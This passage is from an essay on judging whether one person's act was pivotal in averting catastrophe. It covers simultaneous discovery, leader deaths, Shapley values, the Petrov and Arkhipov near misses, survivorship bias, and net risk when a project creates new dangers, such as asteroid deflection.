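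She will not know which case she is in, so she has to weigh them. With a 60% chance that a rival would have finished at the same time, a 35% chance of a two-year delay and a 5% chance that nobody would have built the system this century, her expected effect is:

0.6 × 0 + 0.35 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.05 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 2.85 × 10⁻⁸

Almost nine-tenths of this comes from the 5% chance that nobody else would have done the work. A small change in that chance matters far more than whether the delay was two years or three, so she would be wasting effort by arguing over the delay.

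This assumes that the danger is equally likely to arrive in any year. If astronomers know that an asteroid will hit in March, and a rival would have sent the correction in April, the delay is as bad as no correction at all. But a delay of two years may do no harm if the asteroid is thirty years away. A claimant who says "I brought this forward by two years" therefore also has to say how much of the risk fell in those two years.

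### Simultaneous discovery

Sociologists have long used the history of science to argue that individual discoverers are replaceable. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and four astronomers found sunspots in 1611. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other. *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010) quotes Ogburn and Thomas asking whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once there were railways and electric motors.

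In some of the entries, however, the second discovery came long after the first. Gregor Mendel worked out his results on heredity in 1865, and three botanists rediscovered them in 1900. Mendel was replaceable in the sense that someone else would eventually have made the discovery, but if humanity had needed it by 1880, nobody else would have supplied it in time.

The sociologist Robert Merton went further than Ogburn and Thomas. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed in 1961 that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, and that those made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. Part of his evidence came from the case of Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished at his death. Other scientists made them again without knowing of his work.

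Ione (2026), in *Multiple Discovery*, reports the objection that this view does not account for discoveries that only one person ever made. Merton's defenders can answer that once a discovery is widely known, nobody has any reason to make it again. That is true, but it makes the view very hard to test. If a discovery made by only one person always counts as one that somebody else would have made later, no published record could count against the view.

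In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that are "still poorly identified". Historians know about the scientists who succeeded, but usually not about those who worked on the same problem and failed, so nobody can say how many scientists, of what ability, must work on a problem to make a solution very likely within a given time. He warned that if funders cut the number of teams to avoid duplication, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable".

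A simple model shows how much the number matters. If each rival team has a 10% chance a year of solving a problem, independently of the others, then ten teams have a 1 − 0.9²⁰ chance of solving it within two years, or about 88%. A single team has a 19% chance. The engineer with ten rivals is nearly redundant over two years and the engineer with one rival is not, even if they are equally good at their jobs. (If all ten teams lack the same instrument, their chances are not independent, and counting the teams will make her look more replaceable than she is.)

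Merton also thought that other people would eventually have made a scientific genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many people to make them all. Such a scientist may be hard to replace even if somebody else could easily have produced any one of her results. If a planetary defence needs ten of her results, and there is an independent 90% chance for each that somebody else would have reached it in time, the chance that others would have reached all ten is only about 35%.

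Other scientists may also ignore a discovery, as they did Mendel's. Merton argued that repeated discoveries are useful because each makes the scientific community more likely to notice. If nobody read the memo from the first person to find an error, that person may have made no difference, and the second person to find it may have saved the mission.

Lists like the one from 1922 don't show how many discoveries had only one discoverer. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* discusses a study of evolutionary biology by Painter and colleagues that does count them. They looked for new technical terms in papers from 2007 onwards and kept the 3,488 that appeared again in a later year. In 197 cases (5.6%), more than one paper introduced the term in the same year. Clancy thinks the true rate of independent discovery is more like 2% or 3%, partly because some of those papers had the same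 author.

Two people fairly rarely publish the same new idea in the same year, at least in this field. This is some evidence against assuming that a rival would have finished at the same time. But the count leaves out any scientist who would have had the idea three years later, so it isn't evidence that the other 97% of ideas would have stayed undiscovered.

### When leaders die in office

We might expect heads of government to be harder to replace than scientists. If one scientist misses a law of nature, another can still find it later, but a head of government makes choices that a successor may be unable to make again. This is hard to test, since countries often change their leaders because the economy is doing badly, and a recovery under the new leader might have happened anyway.

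Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They found 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000 with usable data, and left out assassinations because political or economic changes may prompt them. For each death, they compared the country's average economic growth in the five years before and the five years after, excluding the year of the death. If leaders are interchangeable, growth should change no more around a leader's death than at other times.

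The variance of the changes in growth was 31% higher than chance alone would produce. From this, Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, a very large effect. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year after his death.

In the 29 cases where the dead leader had been an autocrat, the estimate rose to 2.1 percentage points, and the effect was particularly strong where there were no political parties. There was no detectable effect in the 22 cases from democracies. A check that repeated the comparison with dates five and six years before the real deaths found nothing unusual.

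The statistical evidence is weaker than the size of the effect suggests. If leaders made no difference, one of the study's two main tests would give a result this strong about 6% of the time, and the other about 2%. Also excluding the two years after each death raised the second figure to 17%. Leaders who die in office are also about eight years older than leaders in general.

A more serious limitation for existential risk is that a leader's effect on average growth is a poor guide to what the same leader would do in a nuclear crisis. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but wars are rare enough that 57 deaths might be too few to detect a change.

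Evidence like this can show that some people in a position matter a great deal without showing which ones. The average change in growth was almost exactly zero, because some successors did better and others did worse. When Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate the contributions of individual leaders in *Leader Value Added*, they found that few were statistically significant.

The study is still a useful model for judging other claims, because it compares each leader with the person who actually took over. Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officers whom many people credit with preventing nuclear war, would likewise be compared with whoever else might have held their posts at the time. The study also suggests that people are hardest to replace where nobody can overrule them. The engineer is more like a prime minister with a parliament than like Mao if three reviewers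 have to approve her correction and would have checked the figures even without her.

### When several people are each enough, or each necessary

Comparing the world with and without one person gives strange results when several people contribute to the same outcome. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) uses calculus as an example. Without Newton, Leibniz would still have invented it, and without Leibniz, Newton would have. Each man's counterfactual effect is therefore zero, even though they produced calculus between them. An outcome like this is overdetermined, meaning that several people each do enough to bring it about, so none of them is pivotal.

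Joint necessity is the opposite case. Sempere imagines that saving a life takes a charity to hand out mosquito nets, GiveWell to evaluate the charity, the philosopher Peter Singer to make such giving popular, and a donor to pay. If all four are needed, each can truthfully claim to have saved a whole life, so their claims add up to four lives when only one was saved.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, is a way of dividing the credit so that the shares add up to the total. To calculate it, we imagine the people joining the project one at a time and note how much each adds on arrival. The amount depends on who is already there, so we do this for every possible order and take the average. For *n* people there are *n*! orders, and person *i* receives:

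(1/*n*!) × the sum, over all orders, of [*v*(those before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(those before *i*)]

Here *v* is what a given group could achieve without the others.

Suppose an asteroid mission needs an astronomer to spot the asteroid and either an engineer or her colleague to correct the course. All three do their part, and the mission succeeds. We count success as 1 and failure as 0, and look for the person whose arrival turns failure into success.

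| Order of joining | Whose arrival makes the mission succeed |
|---|---|
| Astronomer, engineer, colleague | Engineer |
| Astronomer, colleague, engineer | Colleague |
| Engineer, astronomer, colleague | Astronomer |
| Colleague, astronomer, engineer | Astronomer |
| Engineer, colleague, astronomer | Astronomer |
| Colleague, engineer, astronomer | Astronomer |

The astronomer makes the difference in four of the six orders and so gets two-thirds of the credit. The engineer and her colleague get one-sixth each. Sempere arrives at the same split for an organisation with one vacancy and two equally good applicants. With three applicants, the organisation's share rises to three-quarters. Much of the credit for filling a popular job therefore goes to whoever created it.

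Changing what the mission needs changes both measures:

| What the mission needs | Counterfactual credit (astronomer, engineer, colleague) | Shapley value (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| All three people | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Any one of the three | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| The astronomer and either of the others | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

The Shapley values in the top two rows are identical, although the engineer's absence would have been fatal in one case and harmless in the other. So a Shapley value does not show whether an act was pivotal or whether somebody else would have done it. Both questions are about what would have happened without the act. The engineer's counterfactual impact is zero if a colleague had already found the error, even if that seems ungenerous.

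Sempere recommends Shapley values for choosing projects as well as for sharing credit. In his example, twenty people can work together on a project worth 100, for which all of them are indispensable, or separately on projects worth 10 each. Anyone who considers only their own counterfactual effect compares 100 with 10 and joins the shared project. The group then produces 100 when it could have produced 200. Each person's Shapley value in the shared project is only 5, so people who compare Shapley values choose the separate projects. But if the other nineteen have already committed and cannot back out, the twentieth faces a choice between 100 and 10, and she should join them.

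Joint necessity lets any number of people truly say "without me it would have failed". Suppose a deflection mission has a thousand parts that must all work, and each comes from a different specialist whom nobody could have replaced in time. All thousand specialists performed a pivotal act and meet the uniqueness claim, but none is more important than the others.

Joint necessity can also lead a funder to overcount the reduction in risk. If the mission reduces existential risk by one in a million, each of the thousand specialists can report that full reduction, and a funder who adds up the reports will get one in a thousand. With Shapley values, each specialist would report one in a billion, and the reports would add up to the correct one in a million. *Shapley values an introductory example* gives avoiding this kind of double counting as the method's main advantage.

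### What a claimant could produce

Showing that nobody else would have done it takes evidence about other people, which claimants rarely collect. The best evidence is a record of what rivals were planning. Dated grant applications, laboratory notebooks and draft papers can show that another team was about to do the same thing or that nobody was close. For the engineer, the best record might be the agency's own schedule. If a second team was due to recheck the trajectory the following week, it would probably have found the same error she did. The plans should date from before she announced her result, because rivals tend to drop a problem once someone has solved it.

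An employer's failure to find a substitute is also good evidence, if the employer really tried. 80,000 Hours suggests asking a prospective employer what it would do if it could not hire you. The answer is useful, but employers like to flatter people they want to recruit. A well-paid post that stood empty for eighteen months while several qualified people turned it down is stronger evidence. If the post offered half the usual salary, the vacancy mainly shows that the salary was too low.

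Substitutes are sometimes scarce for reasons that anyone can check. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* gives the example of someone who already has a government security clearance when a national crisis begins. Normal hiring takes too long in an emergency, so this person may be the only available candidate even if a better one exists. Unpleasant or badly paid jobs can also go unfilled. The claimant doesn't have to be unusually talented in either case. The emergency is a particularly good argument because it explains why nobody could have stepped in later.

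The state of the field is harder to interpret. If five capable teams had the right tools and failed for years, it is unlikely that one of them would have succeeded just when the claimant did. If nobody else was trying, it may be because only the claimant could see or solve the problem, or because the claimant already seemed to be handling it. Sempere gives a funding example of the second case, in which a charity pays $1 million for mosquito nets and a government department would have paid $500,000 if the charity had paid nothing. Someone who counted only the actual donors would miss the department. Similarly, a researcher who points out that nobody else works on her problem still needs to show what others would do if she weren't working on it.

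Finally, a claimant can look at what happened when she was away. If serious errors got through during each of her absences and stopped when she came back, that is evidence that nobody was covering for her. Illness is a better test than holidays because people choose when to take a holiday, and a conscientious engineer will choose a quiet month. Jones and Olken used deaths rather than elections for the same reason. Short absences can mislead in either direction. Colleagues may put off difficult decisions until she returns, which makes her look more necessary than she is, or they may get by for a few weeks on work she had already done. If she is away for a year, the agency will usually have replaced her, and her replacement's record is much better evidence of whether she is replaceable than her own opinion.

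## What the cases of Petrov and Arkhipov show

Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov are the two people most often said to have saved the world. Each is famous for one decision on one night, so we can't judge how replaceable they were by looking at what happened in their absence. The evidence is what we know about Soviet procedures and what people remembered, often decades later. The events in Petrov's case are fairly clear, and the argument is mostly about what his superiors would have done, whereas the witnesses in Arkhipov's case disagree about what happened.

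### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet early-warning system for nuclear attack. The Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier (National Park Service, *Stanislav Petrov*). The satellites indicated that one American missile was on its way, then another, until there were five (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*).

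Petrov had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and radar had not confirmed any of these five. He wasn't certain, but he called his commanders and correctly reported a false alarm.

Petrov could not have launched anything himself. His job was to watch the satellite data and report warnings to his superiors. They would have known about this one anyway, because the computer automatically sent an alarm up the chain of command once it classified a signal as a launch. Petrov added his opinion that the computer was wrong. Above him were the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, and only the people at the top could have decided to act.

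The strongest reason to doubt that Petrov prevented a war is that the Soviet Union probably did not plan to launch its missiles on a warning alone. The United States did have such a plan, and people tend to assume that both sides did. Soviet planners had instead built their forces to survive an attack and then retaliate. After a warning, the General Staff could issue a preliminary command that made the forces ready to retaliate. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was also preparing to launch while an attack was still under way, but even then its leaders would have waited for the first nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, which a false alarm would not have produced.

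Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear strategy, disagreed. He expected that leaders who were told of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Frightened people do sometimes ignore procedures. But the Soviet leaders had spent a great deal on forces that could strike back after an attack, so they had less to lose by waiting than leaders whose missiles would have been destroyed on the ground. I would not rule out a less direct route to war, in which American forces noticed the Soviet preparations and responded with their own.

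It is harder to say what another duty officer would have done. The system's designers were proud that computers, not people, assessed the signals, so it took courage to contradict the computers. Someone more timid might have confirmed the attack or said nothing. But officers at all three higher levels could also have noticed Petrov's two reasons for doubt, the small number of missiles and the lack of radar confirmation. They had some practice, because false alarms were common, though this one was apparently more serious than most, since it led to a stern conversation between the defence minister and the system's chief designer.

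### What the witnesses say about Arkhipov

In October 1962 the US Navy was blockading Cuba to stop deliveries of Soviet missiles. Four Soviet diesel submarines were in the area, each carrying one nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know about. Captain Valentin Savitsky commanded one of them, B-59. Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was also on board.

On 27 October American destroyers found B-59 and dropped practice depth charges as a signal to surface. Washington had explained this signal to Moscow, but the submarine commanders later said they never received the message, according to the National Security Archive (2012), which publishes declassified documents. One American crew, annoyed at having only practice charges, packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes so that they would explode close to the hull. Inside the submarine, the temperature was 45 to 50°C, men were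 fainting, and Savitsky could not reach Moscow.

The best-known account of what happened next comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intelligence group on B-59. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes Savitsky ordering an officer to prepare the nuclear torpedo and shouting, "We will die, but we will sink them all". Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

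Orlov's recollection includes no vote or veto. *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis* (Isachenkov, 2002), an article about the Russian book that printed the recollection, does not mention Arkhipov. The vote appears in a post by Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog about nuclear weapons. In this version, three officers had agreed to fire only if all of them were in favour, and Arkhipov alone refused. The historian Serhii Plokhy later wrote a much more detailed account of B-59 but did not confirm the vote, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

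Arkhipov told a different story in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, a 1997 talk in which he did not claim to have stopped anyone from doing anything. He placed the danger after the submarine had surfaced, when an American aircraft flew low overhead, dazzled the men on the bridge with searchlights and began firing. Savitsky could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and once the submarine was under water, nobody would have doubted that they were at war. But the light had blinded him, so he could not give orders. When he could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past them.

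Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a third version in a 2012 interview, which the National Security Archive (2022) summarises. In his account, the danger also arose while the submarine was on the surface, but Savitsky did call for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer was blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still at the top, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back.

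Peace News, drawing on Plokhy's book, reports that two more crew members, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, remembered one order under water and a second after surfacing. By then an American ship, the USS *Cony*, was flashing an apology for the aircraft's behaviour. Arkhipov saw the signal and shouted down to stop the preparations.

| Witness | Where he was | What he said about the order |
|---|---|---|
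| Arkhipov, in public | On the conning tower | The captain was dazzled and could not give one |
| Orlov | On board, below | Given under water, then dropped after discussion |
| Leonenko and Mikhailov | On board, below | Given under water and again after surfacing |
| Ketov | On another submarine | Given on the surface, but never reached the torpedo officer |

Four of the five witnesses agree that Savitsky ordered the torpedo, but their accounts are not all independent. Orlov's story appeared in a Russian newspaper in 1995 and may have influenced what the others remembered. Ketov heard about the night from Arkhipov, as did Arkhipov's wife, Olga, according to National Geographic (2016). Their accounts therefore both repeat Arkhipov's private version, which differs from what he said in public. None of the other witnesses saw what happened on the conning tower.

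Arkhipov also had a reason to play the incident down. He began his talk by attacking the newspaper article as part of a plot against the Soviet armed forces. A report that the commanders drafted in December 1962 does not mention the incident, but we would expect that whether nothing happened or they were hiding it. According to Burr and Blanton's *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002), the other commanders did not believe that Savitsky would have given such an order. Savitsky probably did give one, but it is much less clear whether he meant to go through with it. Some people think he only lost his temper for a moment, according to The National Interest's *En Route to Cuba, a Russian Submarine Almost Destroyed the World*.

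### Whether Savitsky needed Arkhipov's consent

According to Peace News, Savitsky could fire only if both Arkhipov and Maslennikov agreed. Isachenkov, reporting on the Russian book, says that only a direct order from the Soviet defence minister could authorise a nuclear torpedo. An incident on B-130, another of the submarines, fits this stricter rule. When its captain, Nikolai Shumkov, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, the officer in charge of the nuclear weapon warned him that arming it required permission from headquarters.

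*Cuban Missile Crisis* (Stricker, 2023) quotes Ketov, who remembered looser instructions. He recalled that a vice-admiral told the captains before they left that they could use their nuclear weapons if an attack holed the hull below the waterline, if gunfire holed it above the waterline, or if Moscow ordered it. The vice-admiral then advised them to use the weapons first and work out what to do afterwards.

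No witness describes a hole in B-59's hull, and the submarine had no order from Moscow. So Savitsky had no authority to fire even under the looser instructions, even with Arkhipov's consent. An exhausted captain might have tried anyway, so it matters who could have stopped him. The torpedo was not fully ready for use. The officer assigned to guard it slept beside it and had the only keys to load it, so Savitsky needed at least his cooperation.

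Arkhipov may have been the person best placed to calm Savitsky, since he was of equal or higher rank. But on Leonenko's account, the signals officer got stuck in the hatch with his searchlight, and the delay gave Arkhipov time to see the apology from the *Cony*. The Big Issue credits this "dumb luck" with saving the world. A later Arms Control Wonk post names a new hero in Gary Slaughter, the young American who signalled the apology. If the delay, the apology and Arkhipov were all necessary, the rescue can be credited to each of them. In The American Scholar's version, both Arkhipov and Savitsky saw the signal, so Arkhipov might not have been needed.

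The Americans forced two other submarines to the surface besides B-59. Neither captain fired his nuclear torpedo, although Arkhipov was not there to restrain them. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that the conditions might have led commanders to think about using nuclear weapons on more than one occasion. But Shumkov, one of the two captains, later told his subordinates that he had never intended to use the torpedo because it would have destroyed his own submarine too. Two captains are a small sample, and Savitsky may have been closer to breaking point than either.

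### From the incident to an existential catastrophe

Even if Petrov's colleague would have confirmed the attack, or Savitsky would have insisted on firing, several more things had to go wrong for a catastrophe to follow. The historians and analysts cited here give no probabilities for these steps, so the figures in this table are my own and only illustrate the reasoning. Each figure assumes that everything above it in the column has happened.

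| What has to be true | Petrov | Arkhipov |
|---|---|---|
| Without him, the other decision is made | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
| The other people whose cooperation is needed go along with it | 1 in 20 | 1 in 4 |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| The war becomes general | 9 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| The result is existential | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 |

Petrov's effect depends on how likely it was that another duty officer would have confirmed the attack, that all three command centres above him would have believed it, and that Soviet leaders would then have launched without waiting for an explosion. A launch would very likely have led to general war, because the leaders would have thought they were answering an American attack.

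For Arkhipov, the first figure combines a 1 in 2 chance that Savitsky seriously meant to fire with a 1 in 5 chance that no other person or event would have changed his mind. The crew would then have had to obey him, and the torpedo would have had to work.

I have estimated a one-half chance that a nuclear explosion among American warships would have led to a general war. Burr and Blanton expected a nuclear response, and the American carriers had nuclear depth charges on board. Up to 72 American bombers with nuclear weapons were in the air at any time during the crisis. According to an article hosted by George Mason University, Savitsky's order brought a third world war closer than either leader realised. But using a nuclear depth charge against one submarine would have been a smaller escalation than attacking a city, and Plokhy argues that Kennedy and Khrushchev avoided war because both were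 afraid of nuclear weapons, so they might have stopped after the first exchange.

The last step, from nuclear war to existential catastrophe, gets the least attention. Atkins's *Stanislav Petrov* suggests that a war in 1983 could have killed between 136 and 288 million people. This would have been the worst event in history, but even the higher figure is only about 6% of the roughly 4.7 billion people then alive. For the war to be an existential catastrophe, something else would have had to kill nearly everyone or prevent the survivors from ever rebuilding. The most plausible candidate is smoke from burning cities, which could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. The resulting famine might kill far more people than the bombs but could still leave many alive. I have used a lower figure for 1962 because the Soviet Union had far fewer weapons then.

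Multiplying the figures gives each man's chance of having prevented a general nuclear war, and then of having averted an existential catastrophe:

| | General nuclear war | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Petrov | 1 in 444 | about 1 in 9,000 |
| Arkhipov | 1 in 160 | 1 in 8,000 |

The estimate for Petrov depends heavily on who is right about Soviet plans. Someone who agrees with Blair might raise the second and third figures in Petrov's column to one half each. The chance that Petrov prevented a general war would then be about 11%, and the chance that he averted an existential catastrophe would be about 1 in 180, fifty times the original estimate.

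Even the sceptical figures are very high for a single person. A chance of 1 in 9,000 is more than 100,000 times the asteroid engineer's one in a billion. A 1 in 444 chance of preventing a war that would have killed 136 to 288 million people would save about 300,000 to 650,000 lives on average. Petrov may well have done more good in one night than almost anyone does in a career, although he probably did not save the world.

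### Why survival is weak evidence

We would still be here if neither Petrov nor Arkhipov had been needed to prevent a nuclear war. Our survival therefore doesn't show that either man prevented one, though people often cite it to support both stories.

Survival also distorts the record of near misses. Suppose a thousand planets each go through ten nuclear alarms, and each alarm has a 50% chance of ending in extinction. On average about one planet survives all ten, since 0.5¹⁰ is 1 in 1,024, and its historians find that every alarm ended harmlessly. If the chance is only 1% per alarm, about 904 planets survive, and their historians find the same record. Extinction leaves no historians, so a series of lucky escapes looks the same as a series of alarms that were never very dangerous.

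If both groups of planets existed, a surviving historian could still reason that nearly all survivors live in the safer group. It is less clear whether someone who knows of only one planet can reason this way, because that depends on the same disputed assumptions about random sampling as the doomsday argument.

This applies only to extinction. A nuclear war that killed 6% of humanity would have left many people alive to record it, so the fact that no false alarm has ever started a nuclear war is evidence that the earlier steps in the chain are unlikely. Suppose there have been fifty serious false alarms and none has led to a launch. Laplace's rule, which Ord applied to existential catastrophes, would then give a 1 in 52 chance that the next one will. This doesn't settle Petrov's case, because an officer like him may have reported the error in some of those alarms, and so they don't show what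 happens when nobody does.

New documents would be much better evidence than the fact of our survival. If a log showed that the General Staff had dismissed the alarm before Petrov's report reached it, the probability that he prevented a war would fall to almost zero. If it showed that officers were preparing to wake the Soviet leader until Petrov called, that probability would rise a great deal. The Russian records of the submarine mission that included B-59 were still classified in 2022, according to the National Security Archive. The commanders kept the B-59 incident quiet for more than thirty years, so there may be other near misses unknown outside the armed forces, and other people as likely to have prevented a war as Petrov or Arkhipov.

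### A post instead of a theory

Someone who claims in advance to be averting an existential catastrophe usually has to argue for each step by which their work would prevent it, as Yudkowsky had to in 2010. In the cases of Petrov and Arkhipov, anyone can check where they were posted. The Soviet military had assigned Petrov to the command centre that night, and Arkhipov was on the conning tower of a submarine with a nuclear torpedo.

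As far as is known, Petrov never claimed to have averted a nuclear war, and in his public account, Arkhipov gave himself no part in the outcome. Their apparent modesty doesn't show that the stories are true, but it removes one common reason for doubting them, which is that the claimant has invented or exaggerated his own role.

Petrov and Arkhipov also did not have to believe they were saving the world to decide correctly. Petrov had to judge whether a warning of five missiles, unconfirmed by radar, meant a real attack. If the accounts of the apology are right, Arkhipov had to notice that a ship was signalling and not shooting. The right answer would have been the same even if ten other people had been ready to correct a mistake.

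However, armed forces usually add safeguards around posts like theirs. To estimate how much depended on either man, we need to know how well those safeguards would have worked without him, and neither man could find that out.

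## Whether the risk removed must exceed the risk created

Petrov and Arkhipov are famous for urging restraint, and such restraint rarely creates a new danger of extinction. If the attack on Petrov's screen had been real, his report of a false alarm might have delayed the Soviet retaliation, and that delay would probably have made the war less deadly. Most people who think they are averting a catastrophe take a greater risk by building a technology or campaigning for a policy, either of which can make matters worse.

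Skeptic's *An Uneasy Alliance Over* repeats an old Sicilian story, told by the astronomer Carl Sagan, about removing one risk and creating another. The people of Camarina drained a marsh to improve public health. But the marsh had also protected them from their enemies, who wiped them out once it was gone.

### Reducing the risk and averting the catastrophe

The claim that someone's work reduces existential risk is true only if the work removes more risk than it creates. The net risk reduction is *S* − *D*, where *S* is the probability that the work saves humanity and *D* is the probability that it dooms humanity. Showing that *S* is above zero is not enough. If *S* is 3% and *D* is 5%, the work could save humanity, but it raises the total risk by two percentage points.

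By contrast, an act that raised the risk can still have averted a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 5% chance of catastrophe either way, a 1% chance that an act saves humanity and a 5% chance that it dooms humanity. The act raises the total risk from 6% to 10%. If humanity survives, there is a 1 in 90 chance that the act saved it. In that case the person would be right to say that they averted a catastrophe, although it was a mistake to let them try. People who take such risks look better in hindsight than they should, because nobody is left to blame them if the act causes extinction.

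### Why the totals leave so much open

Suppose the existential risk is 10% without some act and 9% with it. Very different acts could produce this net reduction of one percentage point. One act might save humanity in one case out of a hundred and never do any harm. Another might remove the original 10% risk completely but create a new 9% risk.

| | Catastrophe either way | Saved by the act | Doomed by the act | Survival either way |
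|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless act | 9% | 1% | 0% | 90% |
| One danger exchanged for another | 0% | 10% | 9% | 81% |

These are the two extremes. The chance that the act saves everyone lies anywhere from 1% to 10%, and the chance that it dooms everyone lies anywhere from 0% to 9%. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived general limits of this kind in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000). If *r*₀ is the risk without the act and *r*₁ is the risk with it, then:

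max(0, *r*₀ − *r*₁) ≤ *S* ≤ min(*r*₀, 1 − *r*₁)

The upper limit holds because the act can save humanity only if a catastrophe would have happened without it and humanity survives with it. Subtracting *r*₀ − *r*₁ from *S* gives *D*.

Even a perfect experiment could not narrow the range. If someone could perform the act on a thousand randomly chosen Earths and leave another thousand alone, they would learn only *r*₀ and *r*₁. Knowing how the act works can narrow the range, though. If the act can never cause a catastrophe, *D* is zero and *S* is exactly *r*₀ − *r*₁. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. A telescope that looks for asteroids comes close to satisfying it, but a rocket that can move them does not.

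The net is one percentage point throughout the range. But the range matters to someone who claims to have performed a pivotal act, because the chance that she did could be 1% or 10%. It also affects how sure anyone can be that the act helps. In practice nobody knows the two totals, so a claimant has to estimate *S* and *D* separately. If she puts *S* at 10% and *D* at 9%, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one percentage point, there is about a one in four chance that the act raises the risk. If the act could do no harm and she put *S* at 1%, it would still help even if the true figure were half that.

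### When someone else would do the work

The comparison also has to include what a successor would do. Suppose a project would cut existential risk by 2 × 10⁻⁴ and create a new risk of 1 × 10⁻⁴. If nobody else would take it on, the net reduction is 1 × 10⁻⁴. But suppose that there is a 0.7 probability that somebody else would do the project if the claimant did not, and would remove just as much risk. The claimant's own effect then depends on how much risk the successor would create:

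| Risk the successor would create | Claimant's net risk reduction |
|---|---|
| The same, 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ − 0.7 × (1 × 10⁻⁴) = +3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| None | 1 × 10⁻⁴ − 0.7 × (2 × 10⁻⁴) = −4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Three times as much, 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ − 0.7 × (−1 × 10⁻⁴) = +1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

If the successor would work safely, the claimant makes the world more dangerous, even though the project removes twice as much risk as it creates. The claimant breaks even if the successor would create about 57% as much risk as the claimant does. Even a project that removes more risk than it creates has to do better than whatever would probably have happened in its place.

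If the claimant's successor would be reckless, her net effect is larger than it would have been if nobody else had wanted the job. People who work at AI companies because they worry about AI often argue this. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky made the case for Anthropic, the AI company he had joined that year. He argued that many people in the industry do not want to slow down. If everyone who shared his worries left, he said, the others would take over the investment and much of the talent, and progress would be only slightly slower. He would like slower progress, other things being equal, but thought that such a small slowdown would not justify losing the people who shared his worries.

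This can be a good argument, but it depends heavily on how reckless the successor would be, and claimants have an obvious motive to think the worst of their rivals. According to the interview's introduction, Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic because his wife is a co-founder and the president of the company. Rivals can make the same argument about one another. If five companies each stay in the race because they believe they are more careful than whoever would replace them, at least one of them, the least careful, is probably wrong. Someone who works for none of the companies could provide better evidence by comparing what each has done about safety.

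### Asteroids as weapons

Sagan and Ostro (1994) argued in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* that technology for deflecting asteroids might create a bigger danger than the one it removed, even though an engineer who learns to deflect asteroids seems to be doing about the safest work anyone could do to save the world.

They estimated that an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres across would cause a global catastrophe. The impact would release as much energy as 100,000 megatons of TNT and probably kill more than a billion people. They put the odds against finding such an asteroid on course to hit during the twenty-first century at 5,000 to 1. (This is a likelier and less final disaster than the one in a million impact in the engineer's calculation, which would end civilisation for good.)

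The most widely discussed defence was to push the asteroid off course with a series of nuclear explosions. Anyone who could do this could also push a harmless asteroid towards the Earth. Sagan and Ostro accepted that this would be harder, but not by orders of magnitude. They calculated that about 60 megatons of nuclear explosives, slightly more than the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded, could put the asteroid 1991 OA on a collision course in 2070.

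Astronomers then knew of about a hundred asteroids of this size that crossed the Earth's orbit, and roughly one of them per century would pass close enough for someone to redirect it. But there were probably about 2,000 in all, and once a survey had found nearly all of them, a suitable one would come along every five years or so. Even the telescopes therefore carry some risk, because they would also identify asteroids that could be used as weapons.

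Sagan and Ostro thought that the yearly probability of misuse was unknown "but probably much higher" than that of a natural impact. They didn't estimate it, but we can calculate the level at which misuse would outweigh the protection. Odds of 5,000 to 1 against a natural impact over a century are about 1 in 500,000 per year. If a deflection system prevented every natural impact and misuse would be equally deadly, the system would still increase the total risk if the yearly chance of misuse exceeded that. It is hard to be so confident about the behaviour of every future government. Sagan and Ostro reminded readers that Hitler had ordered the destruction of what Germans would need to survive.

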